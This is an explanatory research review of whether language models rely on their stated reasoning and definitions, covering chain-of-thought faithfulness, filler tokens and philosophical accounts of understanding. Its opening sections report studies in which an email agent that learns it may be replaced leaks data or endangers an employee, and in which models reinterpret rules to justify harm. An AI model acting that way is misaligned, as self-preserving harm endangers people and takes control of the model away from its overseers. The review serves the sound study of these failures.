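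Later work tested whether a model needs to practise the reasoning or can learn the principles by reading about them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read synthetic documents about a set of principles before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. In a small demonstration, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B read documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, affordability for one copy and a liking for American things for the other. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy that had read about affordability preferred affordable art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

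Li and colleagues also tested a more serious case, in which the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. None of the training conversations resembled this situation. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
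| Examples with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Reading the documents and practising on examples worked better together than either did alone, which suggests that reading definitions can be useful. Yang and colleagues gave their model passages about many unrelated terms, whereas these documents explained the principles that the examples illustrated. The documents also helped when the examples contained no chain of thought. Models trained this way did better than models that had practised reasoning but not read the documents, so the gain doesn't depend on training a model to reason from the rules. With much more training data, however, practising reasoning alone brought Qwen3-32B's harmful actions close to zero, and the test could no longer distinguish the methods.

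How the principles were written also mattered. After training on bare rules, the models sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

Anthropic reported similar results for its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined to act unethically. Although the transcripts closely resembled the tests, the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the values behind the decision. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well even though it did not resemble the tests.

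The reasons in these conversations appeared in the replies because Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's separate thinking. But the responses with better reasons were also better in other ways. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate rose to 19%, and that step could have improved the advice as well as the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model might memorise the principles without acting on them, so it could still explain them but fail to apply them.

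### Controls for the effect of a stated reason

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the effect of a stated reason on a behaviour that is easy to check. They trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it other kinds of question. In one version of the training, each response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answers. In another, they replaced that sentence with a neutral one, saying that the question came from a larger set of problems.

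| Training data | Boxed its answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answers with the neutral sentence | 62.5% |
| Boxed answers with the stated rule | 94.5% |

The rule had a large effect, but so did a neutral sentence unrelated to boxes. Results for the neutral sentences ranged from 21.5% to the 62.5% in the table. Compared with training on boxed answers alone, the best neutral sentence produced more than half of the rule's gain, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Researchers who compared stated reasons only with bare examples would attribute the whole gain to the reason.

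They suggest that the model boxes its answer because it has just written that it will. Boxing became more likely when they put that sentence at the start of a response. The result resembles define-first prompting, except that the model learned in training to state the rule. The test has no questions where boxing would be wrong, so it can't show whether the model knows when a rule doesn't apply.

Further training may also undo the gains. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model with the fine-tuning method from *Model Spec Midtraining*, then continued training it on harmless, unrelated data. This could erase the good behaviour while leaving the model's general abilities intact. The behaviour survived better if the model had first been trained on the documents about the principles, or if the original fine-tuning had included some of the model's own ordinary answers.

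### Principles the model has not seen before

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, trains models to reason from whatever principles the prompt contains, which avoids the problem of memorised policies. The model drafts a response, checks it against the principles, and revises it if necessary.

Bell and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models first learned the format from examples, mostly from GPT-4.1, that each included 8 to 15 principles chosen at random from a set of 125. Reinforcement learning then rewarded revisions that a language model judge preferred to the draft. It also rewarded drafts that the judge preferred to the original model's responses, so that a model could not earn rewards by writing bad drafts and fixing them.

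In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons on 16 principles left out of training, the judge preferred the trained models' responses to those of models given the same principles in an ordinary prompt. It preferred them in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with models given step-by-step instructions to draft, check and revise. About 50% would indicate no difference. The trained models also did better on principles from medicine and finance, and committed serious violations less often.

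This is good evidence that training can improve the use of unfamiliar principles, since instructions to check and revise did not work as well. But the judge's preferences do not measure how often responses follow the principles, and the training rewarded those preferences. Many of the principles are also broad, such as being friendly or suiting the user's age, so following them may have more to do with tone than with deciding whether a definition's conditions hold.

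The trained models still have the principles in their prompt and write out their checks, so the results do not show how the models would behave without either. Bell and colleagues also left out the legal part of their test collection because they had trouble validating the judge on it, although law is the field where the exact wording of a definition is most likely to decide the answer.

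## Does the answer depend on what the explanation says?

The models that Bell and colleagues trained write out their checks before revising a response, and define-first prompting puts a definition before the answer. The answer is often better in both cases, but the model might have given the same answer after a different explanation. *Reliance* means that the answer would change if the content of the explanation changed, so researchers have to change the explanation to test for it.

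An explanation can also be correct, plausible (convincing to a reader) or simulatable (useful to a judge who wants to predict the model's other answers). The table gives an invented case of each property without the other three, using the question "Is a strawberry a berry?" Botanists define a berry as a fleshy fruit that grows from a single ovary, a definition that includes bananas but not strawberries.

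| Only property present | The model's explanation | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | "A berry is a fruit whose name has more than eight letters" | Says yes because "strawberry" has ten letters, then makes up a new rule for the next fruit |
| Correctness | The botanical definition, which many readers would doubt because it includes bananas | Says yes, and follows everyday usage for other fruits too |
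| Plausibility | "A berry is a small, soft, sweet fruit" | Says no, because it goes by botany without mentioning it |
| Simulatability | "I call a fruit a berry if its name ends in 'berry'" | Says yes before writing the explanation, which correctly predicts its answers on blueberries and bananas |

### Better answers without reliance

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) points out that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it. The model may have settled on the answer before it started writing. The extra text may also let it do more computation, whatever the words are, or the request to explain may change how it answers.

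*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) tests a step-by-step prompt for questions where retrieved documents conflict with what a model learned in training. Claude models were more accurate with the prompt, but tests with inserted mistakes did not show that the written steps caused the gain. The researchers note that their estimates do not rule out an effect.

The explanation can also depend on the answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen3 model write reasoning for answers it could already see. They measured dependence by how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word. When they told the model to hide the answer until the end, its reasoning contained fewer of the answer's words but depended more on the answer. Self-Explain also shows the model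 the answer before asking for an explanation, so its explanations may justify answers more than they derive them.

### Five ways to change an explanation

Suppose a model has written "A slant rhyme pairs words whose final sounds are similar but not identical" and now has to judge whether "time" and "lime" form a slant rhyme. Researchers could change the definition in five ways.

| Change | Applied to slant rhyme | Why the result could mislead |
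|---|---|---|
| Truncate it | Stop after "similar" | The model loses information, or the unfinished text confuses it |
| Insert an error | Write "identical" for "similar but not identical" | The model may notice the error and correct it |
| Replace it with filler | Put in dots of the same length | The filler may help or hurt by itself |
| Swap it | Put in the definition of a haiku | The model may treat the swap as a misprint |
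| Give it to a second model | Ask another model about the same pair | The second model may already know the concept, and its answer doesn't show what the first model used |

In the retrieval study, truncating the steps lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%. Models scored 44.7% with no documents or steps, so the drop is not good evidence that they relied strongly on the steps. As the researchers acknowledge, truncation had probably left the models stuck in an unfinished format.

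*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* turns truncation into a score, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). This 2026 paper defines it as:

CIR = (1/T) × the sum over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the length of the reasoning in tokens and pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. Suppose the probability is 0.5 after each of the first two tokens and 0.9 after the third and fourth. The divergence between 0.5 and 0.9 is about 0.10, so CIR is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.05. If the probability were 0.9 after every token, CIR would be 0.

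Such scores make poor training targets. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models rewarded for sensitivity to truncation wrote shorter, less informative reasoning that often failed to derive the answer. Models rewarded for changing their answers after inserted errors explored and corrected themselves less. A model that catches an inserted error and keeps its correct answer gets a low reliance score.

### Right and wrong definitions, pairs that fit and pairs that don't

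A stronger test pairs both a right and a wrong definition with items that fit the concept and items that don't. For slant rhyme, the wrong definition could be that of perfect rhyme, where the final sounds are identical. "Time" and "mine" fit only the right definition, while "time" and "lime" fit only the wrong one.

A model that applies the definition answers yes, no, no, yes in the order of the table below. A model that has learned the concept but ignores the definition answers yes, no, yes, no. A model that merely benefits from longer text gives those same answers, but more reliably than it would without any text, so researchers also need a condition with no definition to tell these last two apart. The table shows invented shares of "yes" answers for models that, without a definition, answer yes to 75% of pairs like "time" and "mine" and to 25% of pairs like "time" and "lime".

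| Definition and pair | Applies the definition | Ignores it | Gains only from longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, "time" and "mine" (a) | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Right, "time" and "lime" (b) | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Wrong, "time" and "mine" (c) | 5% | 75% | 85% |
| Wrong, "time" and "lime" (d) | 95% | 25% | 15% |
| Accuracy with the right definition | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Reliance score | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

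The reliance score measures how far the wrong definition reverses the model's answers:

reliance score = [(a − b) − (c − d)] / 2

Testing only the right definition would make the third model's 10-point gain look like an effect of that definition. A model that answers yes to everything also scores 0, because the two pairs cancel out. A model that partly follows the definition, with shares of 90%, 10%, 60% and 40%, scores 0.3.

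A model can also score low because it rightly rejects a wrong definition of a term it knows, such as "slant rhyme". The same model may still rely on a definition of an unfamiliar term. Researchers can reduce this problem by saying in the prompt that the term has a special meaning. To test define-first prompting, they would have to let the model write its own definition, then edit that definition and have the model continue from the edited text.

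### What the early tests found

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). The models often then chose (A) on a new question and wrote plausible reasoning for it without mentioning the pattern. This shows that the reasoning left out an influence, but the answer may still have depended on the reasoning, because the pattern could have biased the reasoning, which then led to the answer.

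Lanham and colleagues changed the model's reasoning. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write 100 chains of thought, usually three to six sentences long, for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. They then cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. In a separate test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. One question asked what share of people own at least four televisions, if 30% own one and 24% of those own four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

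The last two columns show the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted the mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without → with reasoning | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% → 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% → 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% → 71% | 12% | 21% |
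| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% → 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% → 96% | 2% | 7% |

How much the model relied on its reasoning did not predict how much reasoning improved its accuracy. Reasoning added only 1 point on the logic questions, yet the answers there depended on it more than in any other task except algebra. On text completion, the model relied on its reasoning about as much as it did on exam questions, but it was less accurate with reasoning than without it. Larger models relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion.

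Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact wording. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over answering immediately.

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) gave an OpenAI model a prompt whose worked arithmetic examples contained invalid steps. One example asks how many chocolates two sisters have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 but still gives the right answer, 39. Accuracy on school maths problems was 15.4% with no reasoning in the examples, 39.5% with invalid reasoning and 48.5% with valid reasoning.

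Wang and colleagues say that invalid examples kept over 80% of the performance, but that figure includes what the model could do without any reasoning. Accuracy on school maths problems was 15.4% without reasoning, 39.5% with invalid examples and 48.5% with valid ones, so the invalid examples kept about 73% of the gain. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found a similar pattern on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. When Wang and colleagues used steps unrelated to the question, accuracy on the maths problems fell to 11.0%, below the score without reasoning.

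The examples seem to have shown the model what kind of text to write. When the model reached a right answer after invalid examples, its own reasoning was almost always valid. These experiments therefore show that the model did not depend on the logic of its examples, but they do not show whether its answers depended on its own reasoning.

### Longer text can help by itself

The early result with dots no longer holds for many models. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a language model could in principle use filler. They trained a model with 34 million parameters to tell whether any three items in a list add up to zero when summed digit by digit without carrying. It solved every problem when a row of dots came before the answer, and failed without them. It learned to use the dots only when its training data also had written solutions whose steps did not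 depend on one another.

Large models can do this without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt also included the numbers 1 to 300 before the answer. Repeating the problem five times worked equally well. On generated arithmetic problems, however, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%.

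*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger gains in open models. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason, rose from 31% to 46% with its reasoning turned off.

The researchers then copied the model's internal states at the filler positions from one question into another. In simple sums that involved recalling a fact, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of answers to the second, so the model was using the meaningless dots to compute.

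A definition can therefore raise accuracy just by making the text longer, so an experiment needs a control for length. Dots are a risky control because they may lower accuracy, as Li and colleagues' neutral sentences did in the car wash study, and a definition could then beat them without helping. A wrong definition of the same length is a better control because it looks like the right one and differs only in content.

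### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought, so their answers could depend more on what they write. But they often omit things that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. According to Brauner and colleagues, models that used a hint often mentioned it less than 20% of the time, though much more often in some settings.

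Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger test of reliance, using three small open models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning tasks |
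|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B (reasoning model) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama mostly ignored errors on school maths and followed them more often on harder questions. The reasoning model followed fewer errors overall. This may mean it checks its steps better, but it also means a single wrong step in its context changes its answer less.

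Two human annotators judged that Gemma followed the error in 24% of a random sample of the hard tasks, compared with 44% according to the study's automatic labels. Both methods ranked the task types in the same order, with the annotators finding 15% on exam questions and none on school maths.

Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the explained variation to task difficulty and hardly any to the kind of error. But on hard arithmetic problems, Gemma followed 64.5% of numerical errors and only 18.6% of verbal ones. The wrong step has to matter to the calculation, just as a wrong definition has to change the verdict on the item.

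The position of a step also matters. Gemma followed 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through its reasoning and 22.5% of errors three quarters of the way through. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found a sharper division in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on competition maths. The researchers located the point where the reasoning so far was enough to produce the final answer, then corrupted 20% of the reasoning either before or after it. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the corruption came before that point and 95% when it came after. Past that point, the model often wrote that it was checking or questioning its answer, but this had almost no influence on the answer.

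Using a different measure, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that the last 15–30% of a chain usually contributed very little to the answer. This suggests that a definition written at the start is more likely to affect the answer than a check added after the verdict. Nobody seems to have tested this with definitions.

### When the answer bypasses the reasoning

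Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, studied answers that come straight from the question and bypass the written reasoning. He replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning on school maths problems with either the correct solution or the solution to another problem. He also tried a method that makes the model depend more on the reasoning. It changes the probability of each next piece of the answer y, given the question q and the reasoning r:

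new p(y) ∝ p(y | q, r) × [p(y | q, r) / p(y | q)]^α

If α = 1 and the reasoning raises answer A's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers B's from 0.7 to 0.4, the new weights are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.23 for B. After normalization, A's probability rises to 0.84.

| Reasoning in the context | Ordinary method | Yamaguchi's method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | Not applicable |
| The model's own | 89.2% | 89.9% |
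| The correct solution | 94.9% | 95.8% |
| A solution to another problem | 43.4% | 27.8% |

The model still solved 43.4% of the problems when given irrelevant reasoning, not far below its score when given none. Yamaguchi sees this as evidence of shortcuts, but a sensible reader would also ignore a solution to a different problem. The drop to 27.8% shows that his method makes the model rely more on the reasoning it is given, which is useful only when that reasoning is good.

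Checking the reasoning by hand is more informative about the explanation–application gap. Of the model's 1,319 reasoning chains, 1,201 were correct, and only 33 of those (2.7%) were followed by a wrong answer. The new method fixed 10 of these 33 answers and made no right answers wrong. It fixed none of the 110 wrong answers that followed wrong reasoning. So on school maths, few of the model's errors come from ignoring its own correct reasoning. In the potemkin study's classification tasks, the error rate after a correct definition was ten times as high as this 2.7%, but the definition was not in the context.

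### Explanations that predict a model's answers or steer another model's

The strongest evidence that models' explanations carry information about their behaviour comes from Mayne and colleagues' study, in which explanations removed 11–37% of the judges' prediction errors. A model's own explanations helped the judges more than other models' explanations of the same answer, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across five families of models. Most of the benefit was therefore available from any reasonable explanation of the same answer, and a small part came from something that only the model itself could supply.

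They also randomized whether the model explained itself before or after answering. An explanation that follows the answer can't have caused it, so these results are about simulatability, not reliance. The benefit ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on predicting diabetes.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave one model's reasoning to others. They used five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and removed any statement of the final answer from the reasoning. On 100 questions that required a medical calculation, sharing the reasoning raised agreement between the models from 25% to 66%. When the models had to infer the instruction behind a few examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

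The models also agreed more on wrong answers, so faulty reasoning steered them too. OpenThinker-7B's accuracy on the medical questions rose from 24% with its own reasoning to 44% with gpt-oss-20b's. But gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 43% to 24% with the smallest model's reasoning.

Pal and colleagues show that the content of one model's reasoning can change what another model does. They do not show that the first model used its own reasoning, since the second might depend on text that the first ignored. Removing the stated answer may not remove much information about it, because the last intermediate result in a medical calculation can almost reveal the answer.

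### Tests on definitions

Mohammadi and colleagues came closest to running the two-by-two design on actual definitions. They gave four models the definitions of a set of labels, then tried every way of assigning the definitions to the wrong labels. As before, a score of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and a negative score is worse than chance.

| Model | Sentence pairs: right → swapped | Mental health: right → swapped | Hate speech: right → swapped |
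|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.42 → 0.27 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.17 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.20 → 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on the definitions and generally put them ahead of what they learned in training, but the sentence-pair scores suggest otherwise. If answers were scored against the original labels, as the discussion implies, a model that followed every swapped definition would score about −0.2 on this three-label task. GPT-4 scored 0.74, which is what we would expect if it followed the swapped definitions for about a tenth of the pairs. The same calculation gives about 30% for hate speech and half for mental health, or less if the swaps merely confused the model. GPT-4 thus seems to have relied on definitions least where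 it already did best.

They also compared correct definitions with slightly wrong and completely wrong ones. Llama 3's score on sentence pairs was 0.36 with correct definitions, 0.32 with slightly wrong ones and 0.08 with completely wrong ones. Phi-3's score hardly changed (0.23, 0.21 and 0.22). GPT-4 detected that the completely wrong definitions conflicted and declined to answer, which a simple accuracy score would count as a failure.

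The results do not separate each definition's effect on items that fit a label from its effect on items that don't, and no condition used filler. The next table shows where researchers have tried each change.

| Change | On definitions | On general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Apparently nobody | Lanham and colleagues; *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* |
| Insert an error | Mohammadi and colleagues, with slightly wrong definitions | Lanham and colleagues; Jia and Mu |
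| Replace with filler | Apparently nobody; Li and colleagues used neutral sentences, but for hidden requirements | Lanham and colleagues; Greenblatt; Brauner and colleagues |
| Swap | Mohammadi and colleagues; Mishra and colleagues, with codebooks | Yamaguchi |
| Give to a second model | Apparently nobody; Ying and colleagues did it with facts | Pal and colleagues |

In all the tests on definitions, the researchers supplied the definitions. Nobody seems to have changed a definition that a model had just written and checked whether the model's answer changed, so we don't know how much define-first prompting depends on what the definition says.

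Results on general reasoning are weak evidence about whether models use their own definitions. Most come from maths, where each step uses the number from the step before, so a wrong number usually leads to a wrong answer. A definition constrains the answer less directly, because the model still has to judge whether the item meets its conditions. Jia and Mu's results also suggest that models depend least on written text when the question is easy for them. If that holds for definitions, a model may rely little on its own definition of a familiar concept such as slant rhyme, and more on a definition of a term it has never seen.

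## Understanding or scaffolding

Suppose someone ran the missing test and found that a model's judgments about slant rhyme did depend on the definition it had just written. One reader might conclude that the model understands slant rhyme, because it can state the definition and apply it. Another might conclude that the definition was scaffolding, because the model fails when it isn't asked to write one. Both readers accept the same results, so their disagreement is about what counts as understanding.

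### Help that goes away

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term "scaffolding" to describe how a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid puzzle. The help let a child do something "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts". The tutor handled the parts the child could not yet manage, while the child concentrated on the rest.

Wood and colleagues expected the child to come to understand the task and so need less help each time. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, stresses that the finished puzzle was not the aim. Wood and colleagues also thought a child must be able to recognise a solution before producing one. GPT-4o arguably met that condition with the ABAB poem, since it correctly identified "soft" and "out" as not rhyming.

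Later writers named the gradual withdrawal of help "fading". Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, argues that help which never fades is distributed intelligence, something a person and their tools achieve together, rather than scaffolding. Much work done with computers is like this, and it makes little sense to ask whether people could do it without computers.

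By this standard, a define-first prompt is not scaffolding either. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing once the prompt is removed, whereas a child who has built the pyramid with a tutor may have learned something. Most AI researchers use the term more loosely, for any removable outside support that makes a performance possible.

Even with children, it is uncertain whether the effect of help lasts. In a 1978 experiment by Wood and two colleagues with 32 three-year-olds, the children whose help was adjusted to their success did best when they later worked alone. The study did not measure how skilled the children were beforehand. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 285 children and found no such advantage. Good performance with help is therefore weak evidence of how well a learner will do without it.

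### Understanding as an ability

In her 2016 paper "Understanding Why", the philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities: following an explanation, giving one, and using it on similar cases. Her account also extends naturally to understanding concepts. The table shows how it applies to understanding why "time" and "mine" are a slant rhyme.

| Ability | Example |
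|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Accept that the words share a vowel and end in similar but different consonants |
| Explain it in one's own words | "They nearly rhyme, but one ends in m and the other in n" |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Told about the vowel and the consonants, judge that the pair is a slant rhyme |
| Do the same for a similar case | Judge that "home" and "bone" are a slant rhyme, and that "time" and "lime" are not |
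| Give the reason for the conclusion | Told that "time" and "mine" are a slant rhyme, say why |
| Do the same for a similar case | Told that "home" and "bone" are a slant rhyme, say why |

A correct definition is evidence mainly of the second ability. The potemkin tasks test the fourth.

Some philosophers reject this account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a dispute between those who think understanding requires an ability to manipulate ideas and those who think it consists in knowing or evaluating explanations. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, counts this dispute among the most debated issues in the philosophy of understanding. Paulina Sliwa holds that knowing the relevant truths is enough. Christoph Kelp argues against the ability view with a thought experiment about a being that knows everything,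 including what follows from what, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. This being seems to understand everything. Someone who already believes that understanding requires an ability will deny that it does, so the example is unlikely to change minds.

The ability view fits the practical question better, because someone who uses a model to label posts needs correct labels more than correct definitions. But it leaves open how much help a person or model may have while exercising the ability, and three arguments about prompting lead to different conclusions on this.

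### The model could already do it

Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, what a system knows, from *performance*, what it does when asked to show that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. In experiments, however, babies stare longer at objects that float unsupported than at objects that rest on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, and may drop their toys because they control their hands poorly.

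A gain from a prompt might work the same way:

1. The instruction "define the concept first" contains no information about the concept.
2. If the model then answers correctly more often, the information it used must have been in its weights.
3. A failure that disappears when someone removes an obstacle is a failure of performance.
4. The model was therefore competent all along.

Some cases fit this well. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experimental model that can process its internal state for longer before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds of processing it preferred "jars", and after more rounds "glow sticks". The text stayed the same throughout, so the extra processing can't have given the model new information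 about jars.

Arithmetic errors can also hide a model's competence. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, asked Qwen3-32B to write a general formula for a word problem and then apply it to a second problem with the same structure. When its formula was right, it solved 181 of 191 problems with ordinary numbers but only 90 of 191 when the largest number had 13 digits. The formulas were equally good in both cases, so the extra errors came from the calculation, and it is fair to say the model grasped how the quantities were related.

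The argument is much weaker if anything can count as an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and if those conditions are defined loosely enough, a model is competent at anything some prompt can get it to do. They limit this by requiring that the obstacle be conceptually independent of the ability under test. Counting letters is independent of seeing an analogy, so a model that fails a letter puzzle because it can't count may still be good at analogies. But connecting "time" and "mine" with the definition of slant rhyme is part of understanding slant rhyme, and a large part on Hills's account, so difficulty making that connection is not an independent obstacle. A model that makes the connection only when told to has stored the definition but lacks part of understanding the concept.

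Removing obstacles can also show that the competence is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and Firestone considers this better evidence that chimpanzees lack language than their failure to speak. Similarly, if a model still misjudges rhymes when given a correct definition, time to reason and a simple answer format, it probably can't judge them.

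The argument doesn't apply to supplied definitions, because they contain information. Wu and Xiao found that having the model write its own definition of an invented workplace term barely helped, so there was little hidden competence to reveal.

### The prompt did the part that counts

The opposite argument begins with the same gain:

1. Understanding a concept includes noticing when its definition matters and bringing it to mind.
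2. A define-first prompt names the concept and tells the model to bring the definition to mind.
3. Someone who succeeds only after another person does part of a task has not shown that they can do that part.
4. The gain therefore counts against understanding.

Pea raises a similar worry about software that makes science students fill in boxes for hypotheses and evidence. The students produce work in the right form but may be "parroting" it. He asks whether they still separate observation from interpretation once the software is gone.

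The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth doesn't follow. Two models could each misjudge half of a set of word pairs, with a define-first prompt fixing most of the first model's errors and none of the second's. If a gain counted against understanding, the second model would seem to understand more, although it can't use the definition even when told to. The first model's failure without the prompt counts against it, but the gain only shows which part of the task it was missing.

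The prompt alone doesn't explain the model's correct answers, either. Judges can understand the law and still read a statute's definitions before deciding a case. In the hardest KLEAR questions, the model had the relevant facts and still had to decide which of two competing rules governed the case. Getting that right is some evidence of understanding, although someone else supplied the rules. When a prompt breaks a definition into simple checks, the model has less left to decide, so a right answer is weaker evidence of understanding.

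### The text is part of the model's thinking

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, looks up the address and sets off. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address in it was among his beliefs before he looked it up. Applied to a model, the argument runs:

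1. If something outside the head does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside, then it is part of the thinking.
2. A definition that the model has written does the job of a recalled memory.
3. The definition is therefore part of the model's thinking.
4. A scaffold has to come from outside, so a model that uses its own definition has no scaffold.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a close causal link doesn't make one thing part of another, so Otto's notebook may affect his thinking without being part of it. This objection is weaker for language models. Otto's brain works without the notebook, but a model remembers nothing of a conversation apart from its context, so there is no obvious line between its own memory and its notes.

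Clark and Chalmers' own conditions raise a more serious difficulty. Otto always carries the notebook, consults it without being told to, and trusts what it says. If he wrote down addresses but ignored them when deciding where to go, the notebook would not be his memory. Models sometimes behave like that, as when Gemma ignored most of the errors that Jia and Mu inserted into its school maths. The second premise therefore holds only if the model relies on its definition, and whether it does remains untested.

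The instruction to write a definition isn't part of the model's thinking, even if the definition is. The argument works best for a model that writes definitions unasked and uses them, and it doesn't work for a definition the user pasted in.

### Why a rule can't apply itself

All three arguments assume that a written definition can be useful. Three older arguments in philosophy show why it can never be sufficient.

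In Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts that (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that (B) two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but not the conclusion (Z) that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs another statement, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and so on without end. Drawing a conclusion is something one does, and accepting more statements doesn't accomplish it.

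Gilbert Ryle made a related point about skill in "Knowing How and Knowing That" (1945) and later in *The Concept of Mind*. He argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then carrying it out. People can consult rules well or badly, and may pick the wrong one or apply the right one stupidly. If consulting a rule well required consulting another rule first, nobody could begin to act.

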